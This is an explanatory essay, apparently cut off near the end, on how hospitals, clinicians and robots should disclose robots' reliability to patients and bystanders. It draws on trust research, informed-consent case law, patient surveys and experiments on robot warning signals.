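# How robots should tell patients and bystanders how reliable they are

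## What a robot's reliability is and who needs to know it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a delivery robot or an automated vehicle. Some of these machines now work on people's bodies, and others move among people in hospitals, homes and streets. When one makes a mistake, it may hurt someone who had no part in choosing it. This raises the question of what people within a robot's reach should hear about how well it works, and from whom.

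A *user* operates the robot or tells it what to do. A *patient* is someone whose body the robot works on or who is in its care. A *bystander* is near the robot but neither operates it nor chose to deal with it. In a hospital room, these might be a nurse who starts the robot, a man in the bed and his daughter in the visitor's chair. Each can respond differently to the same fact about the robot's reliability. The nurse can give the robot an easier job, the man can ask for a human instead if he hears in time, and the daughter can move her chair.

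### The machines in late 2026

Robots are routine in surgery. Intuitive (2026), the American company that makes the da Vinci surgical system, counted 11,710 installed systems at the end of June, 12% more than a year earlier. Surgeons performed more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's systems in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). A surgeon steers the da Vinci's instruments, so the result depends on both the surgeon and the robot. Other medical machines, such as the blood-drawing robot Aletta, do more on their own.

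Outside the hospital, robots were already delivering food in several cities and moving goods in warehouses without human control as of February, but most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI. Delivery robots share the sidewalk with pedestrians, and *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) lists their trouble with road and sidewalk rules among the main complaints. Humanoid robots are spreading too. The analysts Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

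The company 1X also sells a humanoid for the home, NEO, for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. A room that NEO has tidied is therefore at least as much evidence about the operator as about the robot.

### Reliability and safety

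*Reliability* is how often a robot does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. Both the task and the conditions need to be stated because they affect the success rate. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September the Californian company Figure published a success rate of 56% for its humanoids on household chores. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes unfamiliar to them, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour scored 9%. The same robots would probably have scored higher if Figure had given credit for a half-made bed or tested them in one familiar flat.

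Numbers from different tasks are even harder to compare. Rivière and Denain report over 95% for a Figure robot that handled packages through an uncut hour of video, and more than 99% for warehouse picking, according to roboticists they interviewed. The average was about 52% on a set of difficult household and precision tasks by the company Physical Intelligence, such as turning a key in a lock. Most of the object-handling results in their survey come from *robot foundation models*, which learn from many tasks and turn instructions and camera images into robot actions. One such model may fold laundry well but use a key badly, so no single percentage describes it. Rivière and Denain also warn against assuming that a robot can cope with new objects or places without a demonstration that it can, so the 30 unfamiliar homes are the most informative part of Figure's result.

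Safety is different from reliability. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define safety as the capacity to keep physical risk within limits set for the task and the person. Following machinery standards, they use "risk" to mean a combination of how severe a harm could be and how probable it is. A failure rate helps estimate the probability of harm but not its severity. A humanoid that fails at 44 chores in 100 is unreliable, but if it only crumples towels when it fails, nobody is hurt. A robot that serves hot tea and spills one cup in 1,000 would be 99.9% reliable. But if half of the spills scald someone, a hospital where it serves 200 cups a day can expect a scald about every ten days.

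A robot can also injure someone while doing its task correctly: the cup arrives, but the gripper pinches a finger on the way. To capture this, Pagliarani and colleagues propose a safety margin for blunt contact,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

where $F$ is the force of the contact and $F_{\max}$ is the most that this person, in this situation, may safely receive. A positive margin means the contact stayed within the limit, and a negative one means it broke the limit. With invented numbers, a push of 30 newtons leaves a margin of 0.7 for someone whose limit is 100 newtons and a margin of −0.5 for someone whose limit is 20. The robot made the same movement both times. Contact near a premature infant's head, one of their examples, needs evidence specific to such infants. The formula does not extend to sharp, clamping or hot contact, so for a needle somebody has to find a different criterion.

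The robot has to act before anyone can measure the force, so in the same framework it predicts a cautious lower bound on the margin. It acts only if the bound is above zero and otherwise switches to a fallback that its designers chose beforehand. The bound is trustworthy if, in trials, the real margin falls below it no more often than a rate agreed in advance.

### Four messages about reliability

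Pagliarani and colleagues examine the case of a humanoid robot with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The patient could receive four different messages about reliability, each based on a different kind of evidence.

The *track record* consists of counts of past attempts and outcomes, with the conditions under which they were collected. Suppose the robot has tried to hand over 2,000 cups and dropped 30. Its failure rate is 1.5%, with all 2,000 handovers as the *denominator*, the group over which the rate is calculated. If 20 of the 30 drops happened in 200 handovers to patients whose hands shake, the relevant rate for such a patient is 10%, and the 1.5%, though correct, is a poor guide.

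A *forecast* is about the current task, such as handling the cup now in the gripper. A forecast made by the robot is a *self-estimate*, its own figure for its chance of success. A self-estimate can account for conditions that no record contains, such as a wet cup or a dark room, but it can also be wrong. A robot has *calibrated confidence* if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success.

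A *signal during the task* might be a light, a sound, a spoken warning or the movement itself. The danger is ambiguity, since an arm's movement may not show whether it is about to hand the cup over or set it down, and a pause may mean caution, replanning or a fault. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to communicate mainly through motion, using lights and speech to clarify what motion leaves unclear. They distinguish two qualities of good motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it. These qualities can conflict, because an exaggerated reach makes the goal obvious sooner but looks odder.

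The last is the *account after a failure*, an explanation of what went wrong, what it did to the patient, and whether it is likely to happen again. It comes too late to prevent the spill, but it is useful for what it changes the next time the robot handles a cup. Trust recovers slowly after bad events, as Pagliarani and colleagues note, so anyone with a stake in the robot has a motive to play down the spill.

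### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, is the source of much of the vocabulary for the human side. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. People can also trust and rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

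Trust is a person's attitude towards a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine, though researchers have changed how they define it. Lee and See called automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* if it helps people to trust it to the right degree. They noted that these qualities can conflict, since the algorithms that make a machine more capable may also make it harder to understand, and they thought a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice. Pagliarani and colleagues include both qualities in their definition of a trustworthy robot, which is one that is safe, whose actions people can anticipate, and whose look and behaviour give an accurate picture of its abilities. By this definition, a highly reliable robot that nobody can understand is not trustworthy. The definition is a proposal, and other researchers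 have yet to validate its candidate measures, but it has the clear advantage of covering bystanders. Lee and See wrote mostly about operators and held that trust plays no part where a person does not depend on the machine for any goal. A pedestrian has delegated nothing to a passing delivery robot, but it could still injure her.

Lee and See use three measures to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. *Calibration* is the match between trust and the machine's capability. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and *undertrust* (which they call "distrust") is trust that falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment.

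A person might trust two robots equally even though one grasps objects correctly 60% of the time and the other 90%. Pagliarani and colleagues use these figures to illustrate poor resolution. If the person expects each robot to succeed in 75 of its next 100 grasps, they overestimate the weaker robot by 15 and underestimate the stronger one by 15. The errors cancel on average, so the person looks perfectly calibrated, yet they would hand a glass to either robot just as readily, although one fails four times as often. This is a good reason to report overestimates and underestimates separately, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend. The two errors also have different consequences, since overtrust can end in a collision and undertrust usually leaves a useful machine idle.

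Trust lacks specificity when someone sees a robot grasp well and assumes that it will also hand things over safely. It can also lack specificity over time, when trust doesn't follow changes in the robot. A gripper can wear out while its owner grows more confident after months without incident, or a software update can improve the robot while its owner still expects the old mistakes. Asking people how much they trust a robot doesn't fully reveal these errors, because studies of overtrust have found that people sometimes follow a robot they rate as unreliable.

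A robot has calibrated confidence when its forecasts come true as often as it says they will. Trust calibration is a property of the person, and means that their trust matches how reliable the robot is. A robot's confidence can be calibrated even when everyone around it trusts it too much or too little. The aim, in Lee and See's words, is to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", so a disclosure that makes a patient less willing to use a poor robot is a success.

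### When true sentences mislead

An account of a robot's reliability is not honest if it leaves the listener with a false belief about their own risk, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a hospital tells a frail patient that its robot completed 99% of handovers but leaves out that the trials used healthy volunteers. This true statement leads the patient to believe that their own chance of a mishap is 1 in 100, although nobody knows whether that figure applies to frail patients.

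A robot's body and manner can mislead people in the same way, even when no one makes a claim about its performance. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues borrow the designer Dieter Rams's idea of honest design, under which a product should not look more capable than it is. A robot that greets people with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to understand speech. One that can tutor a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking. People assume the robot has the missing skills because such skills occur together in humans.

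This makes the test hard to pass. Malle and colleagues doubt that explicit information can always undo such impressions, because people do not read manuals, and eyes, speech and self-propelled movement strongly influence even those who know better. Even if a speaker cannot answer for everything a listener infers, the speaker can find out what the listener believes. Someone who has just explained a robot to a patient can ask how often the patient thinks it would go wrong with a person like them, and what would happen then. If the answer is far off, the explanation has not worked yet. The same is true if the patient comes away terrified of a safe machine, because that patient also holds a false belief about the risk.

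### Four views of who should tell

One view is that hospitals and manufacturers owe patients the robot's track record before it touches them. Another is that the robot should signal its own limits as it works, when the warning is useful. A third is that a responsible human, such as a clinician, should tell people how reliable the robot is, because a human can answer questions and take responsibility for the robot. A fourth is that ordinary people should not have to judge a robot's reliability at all, and that a robot should come near them only after a regulator or certifier has checked the evidence that it meets a set safety standard. This checked evidence is called *assurance*.

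Much of the disagreement is about facts. To disclose a robot's record, somebody must be able to state an honest failure rate, even though the robot's software changes and its patients differ. A robot can signal its limits only if it can detect them. Whether a human or a robot gives the information, it does little good if it doesn't help people make better decisions, and it is not obvious how anyone would brief every stranger on a pavement. Some disagreement would remain even if the facts were settled, because people also differ on whether patients have a right to know the odds when knowing them would not change the treatment.

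## The view that patients are owed the robot's record before it touches them

Doctors already have a duty to tell patients about the risks of a treatment before they start it. A patient who agrees after hearing the risks has given *informed consent*. People who want hospitals to disclose a robot's track record would extend this duty to cover the robot.

They start from the fact that the patient bears the harm. If a robot tears a vein, the patient gets the bruise, and nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer can take it on instead. The patient can also refuse easily only beforehand, since a warning is of little use once the anaesthetic has taken hold. To decide, a patient needs to know how large the risk is, what the alternatives are, and how new the method is. Novelty matters because the risks of a new method may not have shown up yet. *Informed consent for innovative surgery* (Char, Hills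 and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of keyhole gallbladder removal, which surgeons adopted widely before anyone found that it raised the risk of injury to the bile duct.

On this view, the choice belongs to patients because it concerns their own bodies. The argument does not depend on informed patients choosing better, so it would still hold if disclosure were found to change few decisions.

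### What a reasonable patient would want to know

Informed consent grew out of the law of assault. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin traced it to cases in which a patient agreed to one operation and the surgeon performed another, or a dentist pulled six teeth without permission. Later courts decided that a patient who agrees to the right operation without knowing its risks has not properly consented either.

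In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave an influential answer to the question of which risks a doctor must disclose. The doctor must disclose a risk if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment. The doctor must also disclose the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. The court set no percentage above which a risk counts as material, because "there is no bright line separating the significant from the insignificant".

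The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Under its test, as the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn (2016) summarise it, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Suppose a blood-drawing robot misses the vein in 4 out of 100 draws. Many people would not mind. But a woman who has just told the nurse that her last three blood draws failed would probably care, and under the second half of the test her doctor should know that. The doctor therefore has to talk with the patient rather than hand over a form. The exceptions are narrow, such as when the patient is unconscious or when the information would seriously damage their health.

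Courts in about half of American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the other half by what a reasonable physician would, according to Char and colleagues. Outside clinical trials, surgeons had no general legal duty to tell patients that a procedure was new. One North Carolina court did find a duty to disclose both that a procedure was new and that its risks were uncertain, but a court later declined to follow that ruling when applying the same statute.

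### Whether surgeons must disclose their own records

A robot's record is more like a surgeon's record than a list of side effects, so the closest precedents are cases about inexperienced surgeons. American courts have disagreed sharply in these cases.

Donna Johnson had an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) at the back of her brain. Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon, recommended an operation to clip it. According to her evidence, she asked how often he had done this and he said "dozens" of times. He had operated on aneurysms at that site only twice, and never on a large one like hers. Most of his experience came from thirty operations during training, all on a type of aneurysm that her experts considered much easier. He told her the risk of death or serious impairment was 2%. Her experts cited 10.7% for one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons, and estimated close to 30% for someone with Kokemoor's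 experience. His own experts said 5% to 10%. The clip held, so the operation was a technical success, but it left her unable to walk.

Johnson dropped her claim that Kokemoor had operated carelessly and sued over what he had told her. The jury found that he had not informed her adequately and that a reasonable person who knew the facts would have refused. Kokemoor argued that a doctor has to disclose the risks of a treatment, not the risks of a particular doctor. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. The judges wrote that if an operation carries a 10% risk of paralysis or death in general but 40% with an inexperienced surgeon, the general figure is "almost meaningless" to the patient, and it makes no sense to require doctors to disclose only that figure. They also treated a better surgeon as an alternative treatment, and the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away, had more experienced surgeons. But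 they did not require comparative statistics in every case, and they noted that Kokemoor had chosen to explain the risk in numbers.

The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Alan Andersen v. Sohit Khanna and Iowa Heart Center* (2018) followed Wisconsin. Khanna had performed the Bentall procedure, a complex heart operation, without any experience or training in it, and Andersen ended up in a coma and later needed a heart transplant. The majority held that a surgeon's experience can be material and that a jury should usually decide whether it is. When Khanna objected that nobody collects success rates in a standard way, the majority replied that the case was only about whether he had ever done or trained for the operation. The ruling therefore gives stronger support for telling a patient "this is my first" than for telling them a failure rate. A dissent favored a narrower doctrine, under which patients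 could recover damages only when a doctor hides a known risk and that risk then occurs.

Other courts found no duty to disclose a surgeon's inexperience. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), a case in the Court of Appeals of Washington, the surgeon had learned keyhole gallbladder removal in a two-day class, on three pigs. When Rosetta Whiteside agreed to the operation, he had never done it on a person, and he did not tell her. By the day of her surgery he had done two, and he damaged her bile duct. The court held that only facts about the treatment are material. It reasoned that if facts about the doctor counted, patients could in theory demand to know about the doctor's health, finances and even medical school grades. A Washington court later softened this position, declining to say that inexperience is never material.

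The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001) went further. Cloma Duttry said her surgeon told her, when she asked, that he did the operation about once a month. She had evidence that he had done it nine times in five years. The majority held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent even when the patient asks, because the test concerns a reasonable person and does not depend on how many questions a particular patient asks. A patient whose surgeon lied could sue for misrepresentation instead. The dissenting judge could not see how someone so misled had given informed consent. Pennsylvania has since expanded informed consent by a statute called MCARE, according to FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation*.

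All four courts asked what a reasonable patient would want to know, and all accepted that patients should hear the risks of the procedure. They disagreed about whether the person performing it is part of the procedure. Wisconsin's reasoning is more convincing, because nobody can have an operation without someone performing it. Johnson faced the risk of having Kokemoor operate on her, not the 10.7% risk she would have faced with a world-class surgeon.

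Wisconsin has since changed the law on which the decision rested. *2013 Wisconsin Act 111* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2013) requires doctors to disclose only what a reasonable physician in the same or a similar specialty "would know and disclose". It also requires them to mention reasonable alternative treatments rather than "all alternate, viable" ones, a phrase the court had interpreted broadly enough to include treatment by a better surgeon. The new standard took effect in December 2013 (Karls-Ruplinger, 2014, *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients*). Kokemoor might have lost under it too, since his own expert witnesses testified that they would disclose their level of experience to a patient who asked.

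### What carries over to robots

When a robot works on its own, it is much harder to separate the treatment from its provider. A blood draw by such a robot is a different procedure from one by a nurse, and the chance that the robot misses the vein is one of its risks. On this argument, even a court that follows *Duttry* should want the patient to be told that chance. The argument is untested in these cases, all of which concerned human surgeons. It is also weaker for a machine such as the da Vinci, because a surgeon steers the instruments and the dispute about the surgeon's experience still fully applies.

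The Washington court's worry about where disclosure would end mostly disappears too, because a robot has no finances or medical school grades to keep private. Its manufacturer may have commercial reasons for keeping failures quiet, but those are a poor excuse for withholding them from a patient the robot is about to touch.

Small numbers are also a weaker excuse for withholding a robot's record than a surgeon's. A surgeon who has done an operation nine times has too few results to report a reliable rate, because one bad outcome could be bad luck. A manufacturer can pool the records of identical robots. If 200 blood-drawing robots each make 30 attempts a day, they produce 6,000 results daily, and the manufacturer can define a failed attempt the same way for all of them. That shared definition would answer much of Khanna's complaint about unstandardised statistics, though calculating an accurate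 rate from the logs still takes care.

Pooling records can also hide the risk to a particular patient, just as an overall rate of dropped cups is a poor guide for a patient whose hands shake. On a ward whose staff have never positioned an arm for the robot before, the patient needs the rate for staff new to the task, which is equivalent to the 40% in the Wisconsin court's example, rather than the fleet's average, which is equivalent to the 10%.

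A software update causes a different problem, because a record built up under the old software may be relevant in some respects and misleading in others. Kokemoor's thirty easier operations were likewise real experience, but they gave little indication of how Johnson's aneurysm operation would go. An update can also affect many patients at once. If a manufacturer updates all 200 robots overnight, 6,000 patients are treated on the new software's first day, whereas a surgeon has only one first patient. An honest account would give the old record, the date of the update and the results since. A nurse could say that the robots missed the vein in 4 draws out of 100 last year, that new software arrived on Tuesday, and that they have missed 11 of 300 since then.

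The nurse can say this only if someone has told the hospital. Under a standard like Wisconsin's current one, which covers only what a reasonable physician would know, a doctor may have no duty to tell the patient about failures that the manufacturer has not disclosed. Whether the manufacturer must warn the hospital is a separate legal question.

### Proposals for consent to robotic surgery

Ethicists' and surgeons' proposals about consent mostly concern new procedures and robots under a surgeon's control. Char and colleagues report that the Society of University Surgeons wants surgeons to describe a procedure's novelty as an integral part of obtaining consent. Some ethicists want additional consent specifically for the procedure's experimental nature. Lemmens (2025) reviewed the literature on robots in a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Exploring Factors Influencing Patients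 Willingness to Consent to (Robotic-Assisted) Total Hip Arthroplasty*, and found no standard guidelines on how much technical detail patients should hear or how to explain the surgeon's role.

The works that Lemmens draws on agree on several points. Surgeons should correct the common belief that the robot operates by itself. They should say how often they have used it, since surgeons typically become proficient only after 15 to 95 procedures. They should also give their true reasons for recommending it, which can include their own comfort or a wish to build their skills. A patient may reasonably accept a robot that mainly reduces strain on the surgeon's muscles, but should know if that is the main advantage.

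Some of this advice has to change for an autonomous robot, because patients may instead wrongly believe that a surgeon is guiding every movement. They would need to know which steps the robot performs alone, who is watching, whether that person could take over in time, and how often supervisors have had to. The supervisor's skill also matters, because someone who rarely operates by hand may be a poor substitute when the robot stops. The "alternatives" explained to the patient would include a human surgeon and the wait for one. Patients might also want to know who else is in the room. Lemmens reports that a technician may be present to calibrate and manage the Mako robot used in hip replacements, and that consent discussions often don't mention this person.

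### What patients say they want

Whether a robot's record is material depends partly on what patients think. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Char and colleagues surveyed 383 recent surgery patients at clinics of the University of California, San Francisco, and 85 surgeons at the university and affiliated hospitals. Both groups imagined a patient who needed part of the liver removed by open, keyhole or robotic surgery. They rated 16 kinds of information on a six-point scale, where the top score meant that a patient could not decide without the information. The table gives the share who chose the top score for robotic surgery, which the survey described as the newest of the three methods.

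| Information | Patients | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 77% | 75% |
| Risks that may still be unknown | 75% | 78% |
| Whether the procedure is new or standard | 63% | 65% |
| Whether it is the surgeon's first time | 78% | 64% |
| How often the surgeon has done it | 68% | 41% |
| The surgeon's own outcomes | 67% | 44% |
| How often others have done it | 56% | 39% |
| Other surgeons' outcomes | 54% | 28% |

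Patients and surgeons agreed about risk and novelty, but surgeons considered track records much less important than patients did. Whether it was the surgeon's first time mattered to patients about as much in open surgery (79%) as in robotic surgery, so their concern about experience did not come from the robot. Their interest in how often others had done the procedure rose the most, from 41% for open surgery to 56% for robotic surgery. That information is the survey's closest equivalent to a robot fleet's pooled record, and only a little over half of the patients considered it essential.

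Char and colleagues contrast their survey results with *Whiteside*, where the court treated a surgeon's inexperience as immaterial. The contrast is a little unfair to the court, which decided what kind of fact could count as material and did not estimate what patients think. But the survey does make the court's definition look odd for a test that is supposed to reflect a reasonable patient. The evidence is limited because the operation was hypothetical, the patients were mostly well educated, and they rated nearly everything as important, which is easy to do on a questionnaire. The survey also did not test whether the information would change anyone's decision.

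In the winter of 2024–25, Lemmens asked 305 people in the Netherlands about more independent robots. The participants, recruited through LinkedIn, the university and word of mouth, imagined needing a hip replacement after a traffic accident and rated their willingness to consent to five versions of the operation from 1 to 5. Surgery by hand scored 3.9, and surgery with a robot's assistance scored 4.0, with or without a technician. An autonomous robot under a surgeon's close supervision scored 3.4, and a surgeon operating a robot from a distance scored 3.0. People apparently minded the surgeon's absence from the room more than the robot's independence.

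When respondents had to choose one version, 62% picked the assisted operation with a technician and 19% picked it without one. Another 13% chose the autonomous robot and 6% chose surgery by hand, although surgery by hand had the higher average rating. Ratings for the autonomous robot varied more, which suggests that it appealed strongly to a minority and put others off.

None of these people saw a failure rate, and every scenario described the surgeon as highly experienced. Their answers show how willing people are when they have only a general impression of a robot, which is the situation disclosure is meant to change. An open question about the technician came closer to addressing disclosure. Of the 172 people who gave a view on telling patients, 135 wanted full disclosure, although the question had raised the idea of including it in the consent process. People differed on what the technician's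 role implied about reliability. Of the 108 who commented on the role, 32 found the technician's expertise reassuring, while 23 had concerns, for example that needing a technician showed the technology was immature.

### Whether disclosure could make care worse

A surgeon whose success rate is public has a reason to turn away patients who might lower it. According to the Supreme Court of Iowa, a Michigan court gave this as one of its reasons for not requiring surgeons to disclose success rates. The Iowa majority was unsure that the worry had merit and answered that disclosing experience, at least, would encourage surgeons to get more of it. The worry is plausible, since New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s, and researchers have argued ever since about how much these report cards led surgeons to avoid the sickest patients.

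A robot's manufacturer and the hospital have reputations to protect, even though the robot has no career, so they may want to raise its published success rate. Suppose that a robot finds the vein at the first attempt in 98% of patients with easy veins and 80% of those with difficult ones, while nurses manage 97% and 70%. If half of the patients have difficult veins, the robot's overall rate is 89%. The hospital can raise it to 98% by sending those patients to nurses instead, but their chance of a successful first attempt then falls from 80% to 70%. If the robot were worse than the nurses at difficult veins, turning the same patients away would be good practice. The overall rate would be 98% in both cases, so patients couldn't tell from it which had happened. The remedy is to publish separate rates for easy and difficult veins, along with the number of patients turned away and what happened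 to them. This is easier for a fleet of robots than for one surgeon, who may see too few difficult cases in a year to produce a reliable rate.

The other objection is that a failure rate may frighten patients away from the better option. The doctor in *Montgomery* reasoned this way. According to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, she did not mention a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth because most women who heard of it chose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The complication happened, and the court held that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which of the available treatments to have.

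Much of this objection applies only to a failure rate given alone. "The robot misses the vein in 5 patients out of 100" sounds bad until the patient hears that nurses miss it in 10. The duty in *Canterbury* already includes telling patients about alternatives, so a hospital that gives only the robot's figure has not met it. Withholding this information can also lead patients to choose the worse option, as it did when Johnson was told the risk was 2% and did not go to the Mayo Clinic.

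Some patients will hear both figures and still choose the nurse. If the robot is better, some of them will suffer a failed attempt that they could have avoided. The size of this harm is unknown, because neither Char and colleagues nor Lemmens measured how many patients would choose the nurse. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably conclude that the hospital should keep quiet. Defenders of informed consent reply that a patient may have reasons that the failure rate leaves out, such as wanting someone to talk to while the needle goes in, and that the hospital cannot weigh those reasons for them.

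## The view that the robot should signal its limits as it works

A patient who hears that a robot misses the vein in 4 of every 100 draws still can't tell whether it will miss theirs. By the time the needle is ready, the robot's sensors may provide better evidence. Suppose the robot uses ultrasound to find veins, and the image is clear in 90 of every 100 draws and blurred in the other 10. If the robot misses once in the 90 clear draws and three times in the 10 blurred ones, the risk is about 1% with a clear image and 30% with a blurred one.

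A nurse who knows only that the robot misses 4% of veins can either leave every draw to it or do them all herself. If the robot warns her whenever the image is blurred, she can take over just those 10 draws. Even if she misses one of them, she and the robot together miss two veins in 100 patients instead of four.

The best argument for having robots signal their own limits is that a good signal picks out the attempt that is about to go wrong while someone can still stop it, whereas a track record describes past attempts as a group. Nobody but the robot is well placed to give that warning. The doctor who explained the robot an hour earlier had not seen the image, and by the time a bystander sees the needle miss, it is too late. A signal can also reflect changes that are not yet in the record, such as a gripper that began to slip this morning.

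The argument assumes that the robot can tell a good image from a bad one, which is a hard technical problem. It also assumes that someone nearby can act on the warning. A patient under anaesthetic cannot, so the signal has to reach the staff.

### Ways to signal a limit

The most direct signal is a statement of confidence. The robot calculates a confidence score for its current task and shows it as a number or a colour, or speaks a set phrase when the score is low. A nurse can use a number on a screen to compare one attempt with another, but she has to look at it. Everyone in the room can hear speech, including a patient who may not know how to respond to "I am 70% confident".

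A robot can signal its limits without a screen by hesitating or making a warning gesture, but people have to learn what these signals mean. A sudden stop is ambiguous too. If a robot can't lift a heavy cup and halts with its hand on it, an onlooker may think it is pushing the cup or waiting for permission.

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes how a robot arm can show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. When the hand gets stuck short of its goal, it stays where it is while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the elbow rises while the hand keeps its grip, much as a person strains to lift a suitcase.

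The software looks for a smooth movement that keeps the hand in place, avoids collisions and earns a high score. Each body part contributes

$$\|v\| \, \|x_d - x_f\| \, (\cos\theta)^k$$

to the score, where $v$ is the part's own movement, $\theta$ is the angle between that movement and the one the hand should have made, and $k$ sets how much direction matters. With $k = 1$, an elbow that moves 20 centimetres at 60 degrees off course scores the same as one that moves 10 centimetres in exactly the right direction. With $k = 3$, the value in the user studies, the accurate movement scores four times as much. This matters because $k = 1$ produced an exaggerated lift in which the elbow twisted inwards. The robot makes the movement fast, returns at a moderate speed and does this three times, since people in preliminary tests found that version clearest. The calculation takes about half a second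 if the base stays still, so a robot could do it in the middle of a task.

In the main experiment, 120 people recruited online watched videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeat its failed approach three times. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% identified the robot's goal, compared with 60% of the others. People had more trouble identifying why the robot failed. On average, those who saw the new movements ranked the correct cause second out of five, while those who saw the repeated failures ranked it third.

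People also rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy, although it had failed at the same tasks. This greater trust is an improvement only if people also understood better what else the robot could not do. Kwon and colleagues hoped for this but did not test it. Their method also covers only tasks in which the hand cannot get where it needs to go, so a raised elbow can't show that a robot has failed to find a vein. A designer would also have to check that three quick heaves of an arm are safe beside a bed.

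A request for help also gives people something to do. In the same experiment, people were more willing to help the robot whose movements made sense to them. The request has to be specific, such as "Please lay your arm flat," because "something may be wrong" doesn't tell patients what to do and mostly worries them.

The strongest signal is a refusal to start, because nobody has to interpret it and it protects the patient even if no one is paying attention. The robot needs a cut-off for refusing, like the one Pagliarani and colleagues propose for contact force. For blood draws, the cut-off should depend on who would take over. A robot with a 30% chance of missing should hand over to a nurse who misses 10% of such veins. If the only person free is a trainee who misses 40%, a refusal would make the patient worse off, so it is better to explain the odds and let the patient decide whether to go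 ahead or wait.

### What live warnings change

In *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can learn to use a robot's gestures. In two experiments, the gestures either predicted poor performance by the robot or were unrelated to its performance. Participants considered the robot more trustworthy, understandable and reliable when its gestures were predictive. Those who had learned the connection also took preventive action straight after a warning gesture, which limited the damage from the robot's mistakes.

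Both robots gestured, but only one robot's gestures carried information, so the comparison shows that people respond to what a signal predicts and not merely to a lively robot. But they had to learn the connection first. A nurse who works beside a robot every day can learn this, but a patient who meets the robot once probably can't, so someone would have to explain the gesture to the patient.

Confidence displays have a more mixed record. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked people to operate a robot whose reliability rose and fell during the run. Yanco, one of the researchers, explained in a talk, *Designing Robots for Humans*, that the operators had to follow the right path, avoid hitting things, do side tasks and finish quickly, and were paid according to how well they did. They could change how much of the driving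 they left to the robot. Sixteen of them received feedback on the robot's confidence, and 12 did not.

The feedback did not change how much people trusted the robot, but those who received it made better choices about when to let the robot drive. They also switched modes more often and had a heavier workload. The experiment was small, and the average age was 37 in the group without feedback and 22 in the group with it, so age may explain some of the difference in driving.

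If the result is right, it is encouraging, because a warning is meant to change how much people rely on the robot, whatever happens to their trust. Trust ratings may be a poor guide to whether a warning has worked. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), which reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, found that people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In the 2013 experiment, people lost trust when reliability dropped early in a run, but questionnaires at the end did not show this loss. To find out whether its robot's warnings work, a hospital should count how often staff step in before a failure and how often they step in unnecessarily.

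### What an apology repairs

A robot can also say something after it fails. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people at the University of Melbourne each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The researchers programmed it to fail in three of the puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or failing to close its gripper and carrying on as if it were holding a piece.

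After one of the failures, the robot did nothing. After another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any fixes. After a third, it apologised, named the fault and fixed anything that needed fixing. The order varied, and some people saw the same kind of failure three times while others saw all three kinds.

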